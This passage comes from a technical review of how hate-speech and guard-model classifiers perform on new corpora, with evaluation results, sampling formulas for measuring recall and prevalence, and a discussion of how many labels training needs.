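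The second study, *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026), is more careful and tests an idea similar to the one behind the 2018 word list. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it targets a protected group, contains a slur, portrays people as less than human, or quotes hateful language without endorsing it. The model answers each question separately and is not told that the aim is to detect hate speech in a particular dataset. A decision tree, a short sequence of if-then rules, then combines the ten answers into a label.

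Only the decision tree learns from labelled texts. Its only inputs are the ten answers, so it can't learn a word like "football". The SVM in the 2018 test was similarly limited to listed insults. The checklist can detect more than a word list, though, because a language model can recognise hostility without abusive words.

Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with ordinary fine-tuning on eight language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained on three datasets: Measuring Hate Speech, HateXplain, and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They tested each classifier on the dataset it was trained on and on four others, including HateCheck, a set of sentences written to expose typical errors. The table gives the average AUC over the eight models and, for comparison, over three smaller BERT-type models (BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT).

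| Training dataset | Checklist, own / other datasets | Fine-tuned language models, own / other | Fine-tuned BERT-type models, own / other | Fine-tuning better than checklist on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 8 of 8 models |
| HateXplain | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 3 of 8 models |
| Stormfront | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 5 of 8 models |

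As in 2018, the method with fixed features did worse on its own corpus but lost less on new ones. Two of the checklist's averages rose because some of the other datasets are easier. But this time, fine-tuning still had the higher AUC on other datasets in 16 of 24 comparisons.

Girón and colleagues describe the checklist as more robust, partly on the basis of relative AUC, which divides the score on a new dataset by the score on the original one. A low original score raises this ratio. With the smallest model, trained on Measuring Hate Speech, the checklist had an AUC of 0.64 on its own dataset and averaged 0.68 on the others, so its relative AUC was above 100%. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on every dataset, but its relative AUC was below 100% because its AUC fell from 0.89 on its own dataset to an average of 0.85 on the others.

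A better argument for the checklist is that its performance on other datasets depends less on the training dataset. For six of the eight models, its average AUC on other datasets stayed between 0.84 and 0.90 whichever dataset was used for training, while fine-tuning the same models gave averages from 0.66 to 0.91. The worst case was Mistral 24B, which averaged 0.91 on other datasets after fine-tuning on Measuring Hate Speech but 0.66 after fine-tuning on HateXplain, when it did little better than guessing on HateCheck. Its in-domain AUC was slightly higher after training on HateXplain, so the usual in-domain test would not have revealed the problem. With the other two models, Llama 1B and a compressed version of Llama 8B, the checklist did much worse and nearly always trailed fine-tuning by a wide margin, so the method depends on a language model that answers the questions well.

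After training on Measuring Hate Speech, the BERT-type models dropped by 0.13 on new datasets, while the larger language models dropped by only about 0.02 on average. Neither this study nor the one by Hong and Gauch included a plain word list, but a list that could beat BERT on a new corpus might well lose to one of the larger models.

A user may not need a training dataset. Girón and colleagues also asked each language model directly whether a text was hate speech, without giving it any labelled examples. Mistral 24B averaged an AUC of 0.79 this way on the four datasets other than Measuring Hate Speech, compared with 0.74 for the BERT-type models trained on Measuring Hate Speech. Mistral's average on the same four datasets rose to 0.90 with the checklist and 0.91 with fine-tuning, both of which used labels from Measuring Hate Speech.

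Unlike the F1 scores for BERT, these AUC figures don't show whether a model's old threshold still works on a new corpus. A model can keep a high AUC while that threshold flags far too many texts or almost none. Girón and colleagues point out that a small amount of labelled data is enough to set a new threshold. Without any labels from the target corpus, users of a fine-tuned model would have to keep the old threshold without knowing whether it still fits.

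## What performance should be expected on a new corpus, and how can it be measured?

A user should expect a classifier to do worse on a new corpus than in its published test, but can't tell how much worse from the published score. Unlabelled texts from the new corpus are enough to estimate the drop only if the user knows how the two corpora differ. The reliable method is to label some of the new texts, and choosing them well greatly reduces the number of labels needed.

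### Published scores as forecasts

Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate speech models on three kinds of text. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck's test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on their random sample of tweets. On the random tweets, even the best model for each language or country had no threshold at which precision and recall both exceeded 50%.

Part of this gap arises because hate is rare in the random tweets, which lowers average precision. A model that scored tweets at random would get about 0.7% there, so 9.4% is well above chance. Another cause is that the models confuse offensive tweets with hateful ones. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, and they made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample.

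A model with a higher published score can perform worse than its rival on a new corpus. On Indonesian academic datasets, the best open-source model had an average precision of 90%, compared with 66% for the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. On random Indonesian tweets, the open-source model had 3.5% and Perspective had 11%. The prevalence of harmful text can't explain the reversal, because both models scored the same tweets. The open-source model may have been trained on some of the same academic texts, which would inflate its score on them.

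Earlier tests on new corpora give a rough idea of what to expect. BERT's F1, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.65 on average. But the losses varied too much between corpora to predict the loss on another.

### Why unlabelled texts are not enough

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 source comments, with 80% precision and 80% recall, but flags 300 of 10,000 target comments. Assume for simplicity that all flagged comments are alike and all unflagged comments are alike. The table gives two explanations for the drop.

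| | Source corpus | Target corpus under covariate shift | Target corpus under prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 800 | 240 | 80 |
| Harmless, flagged | 200 | 60 | 220 |
| Harmful, missed | 200 | 216 | 20 |
| Harmless, passed | 8,800 | 9,484 | 9,680 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 27% |
| Recall | 80% | 53% | 80% |

Under covariate shift, a flagged comment is as likely to be harmful as before, so precision stays at 80%. Under prevalence shift, the classifier finds the same share of harmful comments as before, so recall stays at 80%. The texts and flags are identical in both cases, so no program can use them to determine which shift occurred. Under concept shift, the 300 flagged comments could all be harmless by the target corpus's rules.

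Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the source corpus and unlimited unlabelled target texts, a user can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if some assumption about the shift determines the correct labels. Any method that gives the right answer under covariate shift will therefore give a wrong one under some prevalence shifts, and vice versa.

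Someone who knows the type of shift can correct for it by reweighting the labelled source texts. If harmful texts are a tenth as common in the target corpus, each harmful source text counts for about a tenth as much. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested such corrections on requests to a virtual assistant, using a system that answers only when it is confident enough. When requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the system's precision fell to 0.75. Reweighting with the exact new shares restored precision to 0.94, although the system then answered only 46% of requests. Reweighting did not help when the correct outcomes changed but the requests did not, because the requests contained no sign of the change.

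### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), estimates a classifier's accuracy from its confidence. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of the held-out source texts.

1. For each of those texts, ATC takes the higher of the classifier's two class probabilities as its confidence.
2. It finds the threshold that 10% of the texts fall below, so that the share below the threshold matches the error rate. Say this is 0.70.
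3. It applies the same threshold to the unlabelled target texts. If 82% of them are above 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

ATC works if the number of low-confidence texts matches the number of errors on both the source and target corpora, even if the low-confidence texts are not the misclassified ones.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on many image datasets and two text datasets. On Amazon reviews, its estimates were off by 1.6 percentage points on average. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, they were off by 7.1 points, compared with 10.8 for the next best method. With an error of that size, a classifier with an estimated accuracy of 90% could easily be wrong about 17% of texts instead of 10%.

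The estimates were worse when the target data contained new subtypes of a familiar category. On four image datasets, their average error was between 4 and 10 points for familiar subtypes and between 7 and 18 for new ones. A new kind of abuse could cause the same problem. In the football example, the logistic regression assigned a 12% probability of harm to an insult missing from its training data, so it was 88% confident in the wrong label. With a threshold of 0.70, ATC would count that prediction as correct. It would rightly count the prediction for the harmless football post as an error, because the 62% probability of harm is below the threshold.

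This pattern fits the theory of Garg and colleagues, who proved that ATC works in a simple model where a misleading cue becomes more or less closely tied to the label while the reliable cue stays the same. ATC overestimates accuracy if the clearest examples of the reliable cue disappear, which is roughly what happens when abuse becomes subtler.

ATC also estimates accuracy, and not precision or recall, so even a perfect estimate would tell a moderator little when harmful texts are rare.

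### Predicting target accuracy from source accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks and plotted each model's accuracy on new images from the source against its accuracy on a shifted dataset. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line, whatever the type of model or the amount of training data. This relationship is more regular than the theory of domain shift would suggest. In one comparison between two similar photo collections, the line explained 99.7% of the variation.

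The line appears after a probit transform, which stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In a theoretical example, the shift multiplies these values by 0.7, so a model with 84% accuracy on the source has about 76% on the target, and a model with 98% has about 92%.

However, fitting the line requires labelled target data, and anyone who has such data can test a new model on it. The finding is more useful as a reason to choose the model with the highest source accuracy when all the candidates were trained on the same corpus.

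That advice can also fail. On images of breast tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data, models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The linear relationship between source and target accuracy also failed to hold under some kinds of image noise, and pretraining on other data sometimes moved models onto a different line. In theory, the relationship can also break down when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. This is a particular concern for harmful text because people who want to evade a filter adapt their wording to it.

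Miller and colleagues did not test text classifiers. In the 2018 comparison with word lists, the supervised classifier that did best on its own corpus barely outperformed the other two on new corpora, but three classifiers are too few to rule out a linear relationship between performance on a classifier's own corpus and performance on new ones.

### Training a second model to find the errors

Two studies from 2026 trained a second model to predict when a guard model is wrong. A guard model, or guardrail, is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of a language model. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) considers companies whose privacy rules forbid staff from reading users' prompts. Its second model receives a text and the guard model's decision, and predicts whether it is correct. It learns only from labelled public data.

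They used 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks on language models and harmless text. For each dataset, they trained or prompted the second model with data from the other 12, then tested it on that dataset. The second models included GPT-5.4 prompted with ten labelled examples, fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and a small neural network that used text embeddings. The three guard models missed between 46% and 59% of harmful texts on average.

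The baseline is a program that always trusts the guard model, so it is right as often as the guard model is. For the best version of each type, the table gives the average improvement over this baseline across the held-out datasets, in percentage points.

| Guard model | Its own accuracy | Prompted GPT-5.4 | Fine-tuned model | Embedding network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 58% | +26 | +15 | +14 |
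| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | +11 | +8 | +3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | 69% | +14 | +7 | +3 |

Faulkner and colleagues report that the gains shrink as guard models become more accurate. A more accurate guard model leaves fewer errors to find, but this explains only part of the trend, because the gain also differs as a share of each model's errors. The gain from GPT-5.4 equals about 62% of Granite Guardian's errors, compared with 35% of Qwen3Guard's and 44% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's. But three guard models, two of them almost equally accurate, are little evidence for a general trend.

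Reversing every decision the second model rejects would give a classifier with the improved accuracy. Granite Guardian's large gain may therefore be mainly because GPT-5.4 with ten examples is a better classifier than a much smaller guard model.

The gains were also uneven. With Granite Guardian, the two most accurate prompting methods helped on 11 of the 13 datasets, all except LLMail (emails written to hijack an AI assistant) and OpenOrca (harmless requests). With one of the fine-tuned models, the predictions for two guard models were worse than always trusting those guard models.

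The second model's probabilities were poor estimates of accuracy. Even in the best case, they differed from the actual share of correct decisions by about 21 percentage points on average. They were better at ranking decisions. A company could accept the 24% to 36% of decisions with the highest scores at an error rate of 10%, and send the rest to a stronger system. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to rank decisions, not to estimate a guard model's overall accuracy.

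*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) uses the guard model's internal state instead of a separate language model. It trains two logistic regressions on the numbers the guard model computes just before its verdict, one for texts the model calls safe and one for texts it calls unsafe. Each regression estimates the probability that the verdict is correct, and the system reverses the verdict if that probability is below 0.5. Separate regressions make sense because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harmful text, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks harmless text. The two regressions beat a single shared one in all 60 paired comparisons.

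GPT-5-Nano assigned the labels using a written policy. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched those labels, and the share that matched the datasets' human labels, before and after correction.

| Dataset and guard model | Agreement with GPT-5-Nano | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
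| PKU-SafeRLHF, Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuardMix, WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
| WildGuardMix, Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

Agreement with GPT-5-Nano rose in every case, but agreement with humans fell in two. GPT-5-Nano agreed with the human labels on only 92% to 93% of texts, so the correction moved guard models that had agreed with those labels more often towards GPT-5-Nano's mistakes. WildGuard's 98.7% is probably inflated because it was trained on WildGuardMix.

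These tests used training and test texts from the same dataset. To simulate a shift, Sandoval and Topcu withheld ten categories of harm from the regressions' training data and then mixed them into the traffic one at a time, with ten runs per category. When a monitor raised an alarm, they labelled 300 texts and retrained the regressions, up to four times. In 79 of 100 runs, recall and the share of harmless texts blocked returned to within five points of their earlier levels. The median number of labels used was 600, including 300 to check the result. But recall improved in only 44 of those 79 runs, so the old regressions were probably good enough in many of the others.

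In principle, the regressions can also estimate accuracy without new labels. Suppose a guard model labels 95% of texts "safe", and the regressions estimate that 98% of its "safe" verdicts and 80% of its "unsafe" verdicts are correct. It then misses harm in 1.9% of all texts and catches it in 4%, for a recall of 68%. If only 96% of the "safe" verdicts are correct, recall is 51%, so a two-point error in that estimate changes the estimated recall by 17 points.

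On texts from the same dataset, the regressions' probabilities were off by little more than one point on average. Sandoval and Topcu warn that a shift can destroy this accuracy. Like ATC, the method depends on a relationship between confidence and correctness that may not hold on a new corpus.

### Measuring recall with labels

A random sample of labelled target texts needs no assumption about the shift, but it can be expensive. For a 95% confidence interval with a margin of w on either side, estimating a recall of R takes about

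n = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / w²

harmful texts. For a recall near 0.8 and a margin of 5 points, n is 246. If 1% of texts are harmful, finding 246 of them takes about 24,600 random labels. At the 0.7% average that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter, it takes about 35,000, and at the 0.2% they found in Kenya, 123,000. Their Kenyan sample of 20,000 tweets contains only about 40 hateful ones, enough to measure a recall of 0.8 to within 12 points.

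*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) derives the same dependence on prevalence and notes that, by contrast, a random sample of moderate size measures accuracy well. Precision also takes few labels to measure, because the user can sample from the flagged texts alone. For a precision near 0.8, 246 flagged texts give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, however rare harmful texts are. In all these cases, halving the margin takes four times as many labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar rule for classifiers that return a set of possible labels.

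Sampling by classifier score reduces the labelling needed to measure recall. The user labels a larger share of the high-scoring texts, where harm is common, and then weights each labelled text to correct for the uneven sampling. The table shows an example with 100,000 texts, 1,000 of them harmful, in which the classifier flags only the high-scoring texts.

| Score | Texts | Texts labelled | Harmful texts found | Weight | Estimated harmful texts |
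|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 2,000 | 800 | 320 | 2.5 | 800 |
| Middle | 8,000 | 3,700 | 69 | 2.16 | 149 |
| Low | 90,000 | 7,200 | 4 | 12.5 | 50 |

The weight is the number of texts in the group divided by the number labelled. Estimated recall is 800 / (800 + 149 + 50), or 80%. The margin is again about 5 points, but with 11,700 labels instead of 24,600.

The saving depends on how many harmful texts have low scores. If there were 10 in the lowest group instead of 50, with the other 40 in the middle group, about 5,700 labels would be enough. A classifier that misses a whole type of abuse will give many of those texts low scores, so the method saves the fewest labels when the classifier performs worst. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it noticeably in a large sample, as long as every text has some chance of selection. Skipping the low-scoring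 texts would leave the harmful texts that the classifier misses out of the estimate.

Marchant and Rubinstein developed a sampling method that updates its estimate of where harmful texts are after each batch of labels, then changes the sampling probabilities to make the final result as precise as possible. It matched or outperformed four other sampling methods in six of seven tests.

### Estimating how much harmful text there is

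Researchers often want to know the share of harmful texts in a corpus and not which texts are harmful. The share of flagged texts is a biased answer, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed harm. With prevalence p, recall R and false positive rate F, the flag rate is pR + (1 − p)F. Solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − F) / (R − F)

If a classifier flags 3% of texts and has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.01, the estimated prevalence is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.8 − 0.01), or 2.5%. If recall has fallen to 0.5 on the new corpus, the correct figure is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.5 − 0.01), or 4.1%. A researcher who kept using the old recall would underestimate the prevalence of harmful texts by more than a third.

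When harm is rare, errors in the false positive rate matter even more. If recall is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the estimated prevalence drops from 2.5% to 1.3%. At a rate of 0.03, false alarms would account for every flag and the estimate would be zero. The correction can therefore safely use source values of R and F only under prevalence shift, where both rates stay the same. Under any other shift, the user needs labels from the target corpus to measure them again.

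Differences in recall can also distort comparisons. Two forums with a flag rate of 3% look equally abusive, but if recall is 0.8 on one and 0.5 on the other, and the false positive rate is 1% on both, their true rates are 2.5% and 4.1%. Similarly, a study could overestimate how much a new rule reduced abuse if the rule led users to insult each other more subtly, because the classifier would miss more of the insults.

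Design-based supervised learning addresses this by combining predictions for the whole corpus with labels for a random sample. Suppose a classifier flags 3,000 of 100,000 comments, and a researcher labels 2,000 comments chosen at random. The sample contains 25 harmful comments that the classifier missed and 20 harmless ones that it flagged. Each labelled comment represents 50 in the corpus, so the corrected total is

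3,000 + 50 × 25 − 50 × 20 = 3,250

The researcher can apply the same correction to each comment and use the corrected values in a later analysis, such as a regression comparing forums or months. The method requires accurate labels and a sample in which the researcher knows each comment's chance of selection, but it does not require an accurate classifier or any assumption about the shift.

Adding the classifier's predictions to the labelled sample may improve the estimate only modestly. In this example, the 95% margin of error on the share of harmful comments is about 0.66 percentage points with the predictions and 0.78 without them. A more accurate classifier would narrow the margin further.

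## How much labelled data does a supervised classifier need?

A classifier built on a pretrained model such as BERT can score nearly as well with a few hundred labelled texts from the target corpus as with thousands, but only if enough of those texts are harmful. When 1% of a corpus is harmful, a few hundred random texts contain only two or three harmful ones, so the choice of texts to label matters more than their number.

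A learning curve shows how a classifier's score on a fixed test set changes as its training set grows. It usually rises steeply at first and then flattens. How many labels are enough depends on the goal. A ready-made dictionary needs no training labels, so its score is a horizontal line, and a user who only wants to beat the dictionary can stop labelling once the curve crosses that line. Someone who wants to replace human coders needs the curve to reach the level of agreement between coders, which may be much higher. A user who already has a classifier trained on another corpus starts partway up the curve and needs only enough target labels to recover the performance it lost on the new corpus.

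### How fast classifiers learn

Usherwood and Smit (2019), in *Low-Shot Classification*, compared BERT with older classifiers that had no pretraining. They trained each one to label texts as negative, neutral or positive, using 100, 300 or 1,000 texts per class. Naive Bayes, one of the older methods, scores a text by how common its words are in each class. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the classifiers trained on Amazon reviews. Guessing would score 33%.

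| Training labels | Naive Bayes, same kind of reviews | BERT, same kind of reviews | Naive Bayes, tweets | BERT, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 36.6 | 52.3 |
| 900 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 37.3 | 55.0 |
| 3,000 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 38.3 | 55.6 |

On reviews, BERT did better with 300 labels than Naive Bayes did with 900, but its lead shrank from 10 points to 2 as the training set grew. BERT has already learned from unlabelled text that "superb" and "excellent" have similar meanings, whereas Naive Bayes has to learn each word from the labels.

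Training Naive Bayes on ten times as many labelled reviews raised its accuracy by 12 points on reviews but by less than 2 on tweets. More labels can therefore keep improving accuracy on the source corpus while hardly changing it on the target corpus. BERT trained on reviews lost much less accuracy on tweets. Usherwood and Smit found that it scored at most 3.2 points below a BERT model trained on tweets.

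The loss would probably be larger for harmful text. The three sentiment classes mean much the same in reviews and tweets, and "awful" is negative in both. Hate speech datasets differ in their definitions and sampling, and BERT's performance fell far more when Hong and Gauch moved it from one to another. Some of the sentiment figures are also odd, because BERT models trained on tweets scored higher on reviews (about 63%) than on tweets (about 56%), and more labels changed neither figure.

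Models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports another, can learn from even fewer labels. The user writes a short statement for each class, such as "This comment attacks people because of their religion", and the model chooses the statement that the comment best supports. The model has already been trained on this task with more than a million labelled sentence pairs, and the statement describes the class before the model is given any examples.

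On eight political science tasks, a language model with inference training reached about the same macro-F1 with 500 labels as logistic regression or an SVM did with 5,000. With 100 to 2,500 labels, it scored 11 to 18 points higher on average than those older methods. The same language model without the inference training led them by 8 to 12 points, and it had caught up with the inference-trained model by about 2,000 labels. The inference-trained model did well on attitudes to the military but less well on "traditional morality", a category that covers everything from family values to unseemly behaviour. Hate speech is also a broad concept, so a single statement may not describe it well. In all eight tasks, the training and test texts came from the same corpus.

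### When harmful texts are rare

Usherwood and Smit counted labels per class, which leaves out the main difficulty in detecting harm, finding enough harmful texts to label. At 1% prevalence, finding 100 harmful texts takes about 10,000 random labels. A sample of 1,000 contains about 10 harmful texts, though the number could easily range from 4 to 17 by chance. At the 0.2% prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues found in Kenya, 1,000 random labels would include about two harmful texts.

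Harmful texts are rare in a random sample, so many dataset builders search for keywords and label the matches. Suppose a word list matches 60% of harmful texts and 1% of harmless ones. In a corpus of 100,000 texts, 1,000 of them harmful, it matches 600 harmful texts and 990 harmless ones. A sample of 1,000 matches then contains about 380 harmful texts, compared with about 10 in a random sample of the same size.

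The other 400 harmful texts in the corpus cannot be selected. A classifier trained on the matches has no examples of abuse without a listed word in its training data, so it may learn to miss the same abuse that the dictionary misses. If the test texts come from the same search, the test will not detect this. A classifier that finds 90% of the matching harmful texts and none of the others will have a recall of 90% in the test and 54% on the whole corpus.

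If keyword sampling leaves a listed word in every training text, harmful or not, the classifier also can't learn that harm is more common in texts with a listed word than in texts without one. It has to rely on other cues, which may include the topic. Adding 1,000 random texts would correct this, since nearly all of them are harmless and contain no listed word, but it would add only about four examples of the abuse that the keyword search missed.

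### Letting the classifier choose the texts

Active learning finds useful texts without relying on a fixed word list. People label a small starting set, and a classifier trained on it scores all the unlabelled texts. They then label the texts with the least certain scores, retrain the classifier and repeat. If the classifier gives three comments probabilities of harm of 0.02, 0.48 and 0.97, people label the one at 0.48 next, because its label will probably change the classifier most.

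Miller, Linder and Mebane (2019) tested this on German tweets about refugees, Wikipedia comments and Breitbart news articles. Their paper, *Active Learning Approaches for Labeling Text*, is a draft of an article they published in 2020. The texts already had labels, but the program revealed each label only when it selected that text. An SVM chose 20 texts at a time. When 1% of texts belonged to the class of interest, the number of labels needed to reach an F1 of 0.1 was as follows:

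| Corpus | Active learning | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about refugees | 296 | 2,306 |
| Toxic Wikipedia comments | 314 | 1,922 |
| Breitbart articles on Muslim identity | 316 | 806 |

An F1 of 0.1 is far too low for practical use, although flagging every text would score only 0.02 at this prevalence. The active learner did better because it found almost all the rare texts within the first 1,000 labels, while random sampling found them at a steady rate of one per 100 labels. When half the texts belonged to the class, the two methods performed about equally well.

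Pretrained models reach useful scores with a similar number of labels, at least when abuse is less rare. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) built pools of 20,000 texts from Wikipedia comments and the Founta tweets, with abuse making up 50%, 10% or 5% of each pool. They started with 20 texts chosen by keyword and added 50 at a time. A small variant of RoBERTa needed 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of its macro-F1 when trained on all 20,000.

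A model that reaches 90% of its full macro-F1 score is further behind on detecting abuse, because macro-F1 also includes the easy, harmless class. On the Wikipedia comments, 5% of which are abusive, 90% of the full score is 0.73 instead of 0.81. If precision and recall are equal, the F1 for abuse is then about 0.48 instead of 0.63, or about three-quarters of its full value.

With more labels, active learning did better than training on everything, reaching 0.86 on the same comments within 2,000 labels. This is probably because it selected a more balanced training set than the full pool, which is 95% harmless. However, Kirk and colleagues report the highest test-set score reached at any point in the process, which slightly overstates the method's performance. A user without a large test set would not know when to stop labelling.

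Pretraining also reduces the benefit of choosing which texts to label. On the Wikipedia comments with 5% and 10% abuse, active learning with the pretrained model needed only 100 to 150 fewer labels than random sampling. Retraining a language model after every 50 labels takes computing time, so on a corpus where a tenth of the texts are abusive, a team might reasonably prefer to label another 150 random texts.

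Active learning can miss texts that the classifier confidently gets wrong. If the classifier is confident that a sarcastic insult is harmless, the insult will not be selected for labelling. Kirk and colleagues could hardly have detected this problem, since the abuse in both their datasets is mostly explicit. Adding random texts to each batch gives some protection. When Miller and colleagues replaced between a quarter and three-quarters of each batch with random tweets, performance stayed about the same.

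The chosen texts are also unsuitable for testing the classifier because they contain too many difficult cases and too many rare ones. In the refugee tweets, error estimates from these texts were too high when the classes were fairly balanced and too low when relevant tweets were rare. Miller and colleagues recommend spending part of the labelling budget on a separate random sample.

### Enough labels to beat a dictionary

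On Wikipedia comments, 170 well-chosen labels may be enough for a pretrained model to outperform a strong word list. In tests by Kirk and colleagues where 10% of the comments were abusive, the pretrained model had a macro-F1 of at least 0.77 with 170 labels, and an SVM reached the same level with 320. The expanded word list by Wiegand and colleagues, one of the strongest in this report, averaged 0.71 on the corpora used to set its cut-off and 0.67 on others. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ.

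When a category is rare, a classifier may need more labelled data to catch up with a dictionary. In Macanovic and Przepiorka's market feedback corpus, the custom dictionary found rare motives that RoBERTa missed after training on 1,600 texts, only about 60 of which showed the rarest motive. For rare kinds of abuse, the number of harmful examples is therefore a better guide than the total number of labels to whether a classifier has enough training data.

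### Enough labels to match human coders

Matching human coders takes more labels and may not be possible. None of these learning curves includes a comparison with human agreement, but in *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* even deep learning models did worse than trained coders. A practical first step is to have two people label the same few hundred texts. If they agree on 85%, a classifier tested against one person's labels is unlikely to score much above 85%, however many labels it learns from.

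When a classifier stops improving early, the cause may be the quality of its labels rather than their number. BERT gained only about one point on Amazon reviews between 900 and 3,000 labels. The labels came from star ratings, with three stars counted as neutral. Many three-star reviews probably don't read as neutral, and adding more ratings of the same kind would not fix that.

Barberá and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of codings, labelling more texts is better than having more coders label each one. For example, suppose coders mislabel 10% of texts at random and a team has 1,000 codings to assign. Coding 1,000 texts once gives 900 correct labels. Coding 333 texts three times and taking the majority label reduces the error rate to 2.8%, but gives only about 324 correct labels. The classifier can average out random errors over many texts, and a larger sample contains more kinds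 of language.

Rare classes may call for an exception. With the same 10% error rate and 1% prevalence, coders labelling 1,000 texts would correctly label 9 of the 10 harmful texts as harmful, but would also label 99 harmless ones as harmful. More than nine in ten "harmful" labels would be wrong. If a second coder checked only those 108 texts and the team kept the harmful labels both coders agreed on, about 8 correct and 10 wrong ones would remain. The problem is smaller in practice, because coders rarely misjudge plainly harmless texts, but checking the few positive labels still takes little work.

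Miller and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations. They reversed between 5% and 30% of the training labels at random on the refugee tweets, with 1% of the tweets relevant. Active learning still beat random sampling, but with their best selection method, labels beyond the first one or two hundred tended to make the classifier worse. They suggest that the method had already found most of the relevant tweets, so new "relevant" labels were mostly errors.

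### Repairing a classifier trained elsewhere

A small set of labels from the target corpus can be more useful than a large set from another corpus. In *Topic Classification for Political Texts with Pretrained Language Models*, language models fine-tuned on 10% of a small labelled dataset from the target corpus outperformed classifiers trained on large datasets from other domains. With 70% of the target dataset, the language models outperformed those classifiers by 27%.

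The number of labels needed to repair a classifier depends on what has gone wrong. If the classifier still ranks texts well, only its threshold needs adjusting. A user could divide the texts into six bands by score and label 50 from each, 300 in total. This measures the share of harmful texts in each band to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to find roughly the score below which flags stop being reliable.

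A new threshold can't fix a classifier that ranks texts wrongly, for example because the new corpus defines hate speech differently. The classifier then needs further training on texts labelled under the new definition. When Toraman and colleagues trained two outside models on their tweets, HateBERT improved greatly, while the other model, whose classes already matched theirs, gained little.

Kirk and colleagues' tests suggest that extra labels from the source corpus are a poor substitute for labels from the target corpus. When they applied models trained on Wikipedia comments to tweets, and vice versa, the models needed only a few batches of training texts to match the score they reached with all 20,000. Active learning helped more on the new corpus than on the original one. The transfer was fairly easy, though, since even the simpler classifier that Wiegand and colleagues trained on Wikipedia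 comments did well on the Founta tweets.

### Training without labels

Some methods need only class names and unlabelled texts. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023) applies one such method, X-Class, to hateful posts. X-Class starts with a class name such as "women" and adds words that BERT represents similarly, such as "female". It then groups the posts by their similarity to each set of words and trains BERT on the clearest cases, using their groups as labels.

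On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, a modified version of X-Class separated sexist from racist tweets with a macro-F1 of 0.96. BERT scored 0.98 when trained on 4,906 labelled tweets from the same dataset, and 0.93 when trained on 7,079 labelled posts from SBIC. Unlabelled texts from the target corpus were therefore more useful here than labelled texts from another dataset.

X-Class did worse at sorting the SBIC posts into six target groups, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.95 for BERT trained on labels. Its score on SBIC fell to 0.58 when it used the Waseem and Hovy tweets as its unlabelled texts. The word "Asian" occurs only four times in those tweets, always before "women" or "girls", so X-Class learned unrelated words for that group.

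Every post in the experiment was already known to be hateful, and the task was to identify the target, so these scores do not show that class names are enough to detect hate speech. Topic words help identify the target, although they mislead hate speech detectors. Detecting hate is harder with this method because harmless posts have no vocabulary of their own from which to build a class.

Prompted language models can attempt detection without labelled examples. In the 2026 tests by Girón and colleagues, Mistral 24B prompted this way had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for BERT-type models trained on another dataset. Fine-tuning Mistral on that dataset raised its AUC to 0.91, so even labels from elsewhere still help a strong prompted model.

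A few examples may also be enough for a large language model. GPT-5.4, given ten examples from other datasets, spotted Granite Guardian's errors better than the fine-tuned models that Faulkner and colleagues tested. This advantage may not hold in every language or against a model trained on the target corpus, since ParsBERT beat all the ChatGPT models on Persian tweets.

A classifier trained without labels still needs labelled texts from the target domain to check its results. Measuring recall for rare harm can take far more labels than training does. In the table, "not tested" means the test texts came from the same corpus as the training texts.

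| Test | Training labels | Method | Score on the same corpus | Score on a new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
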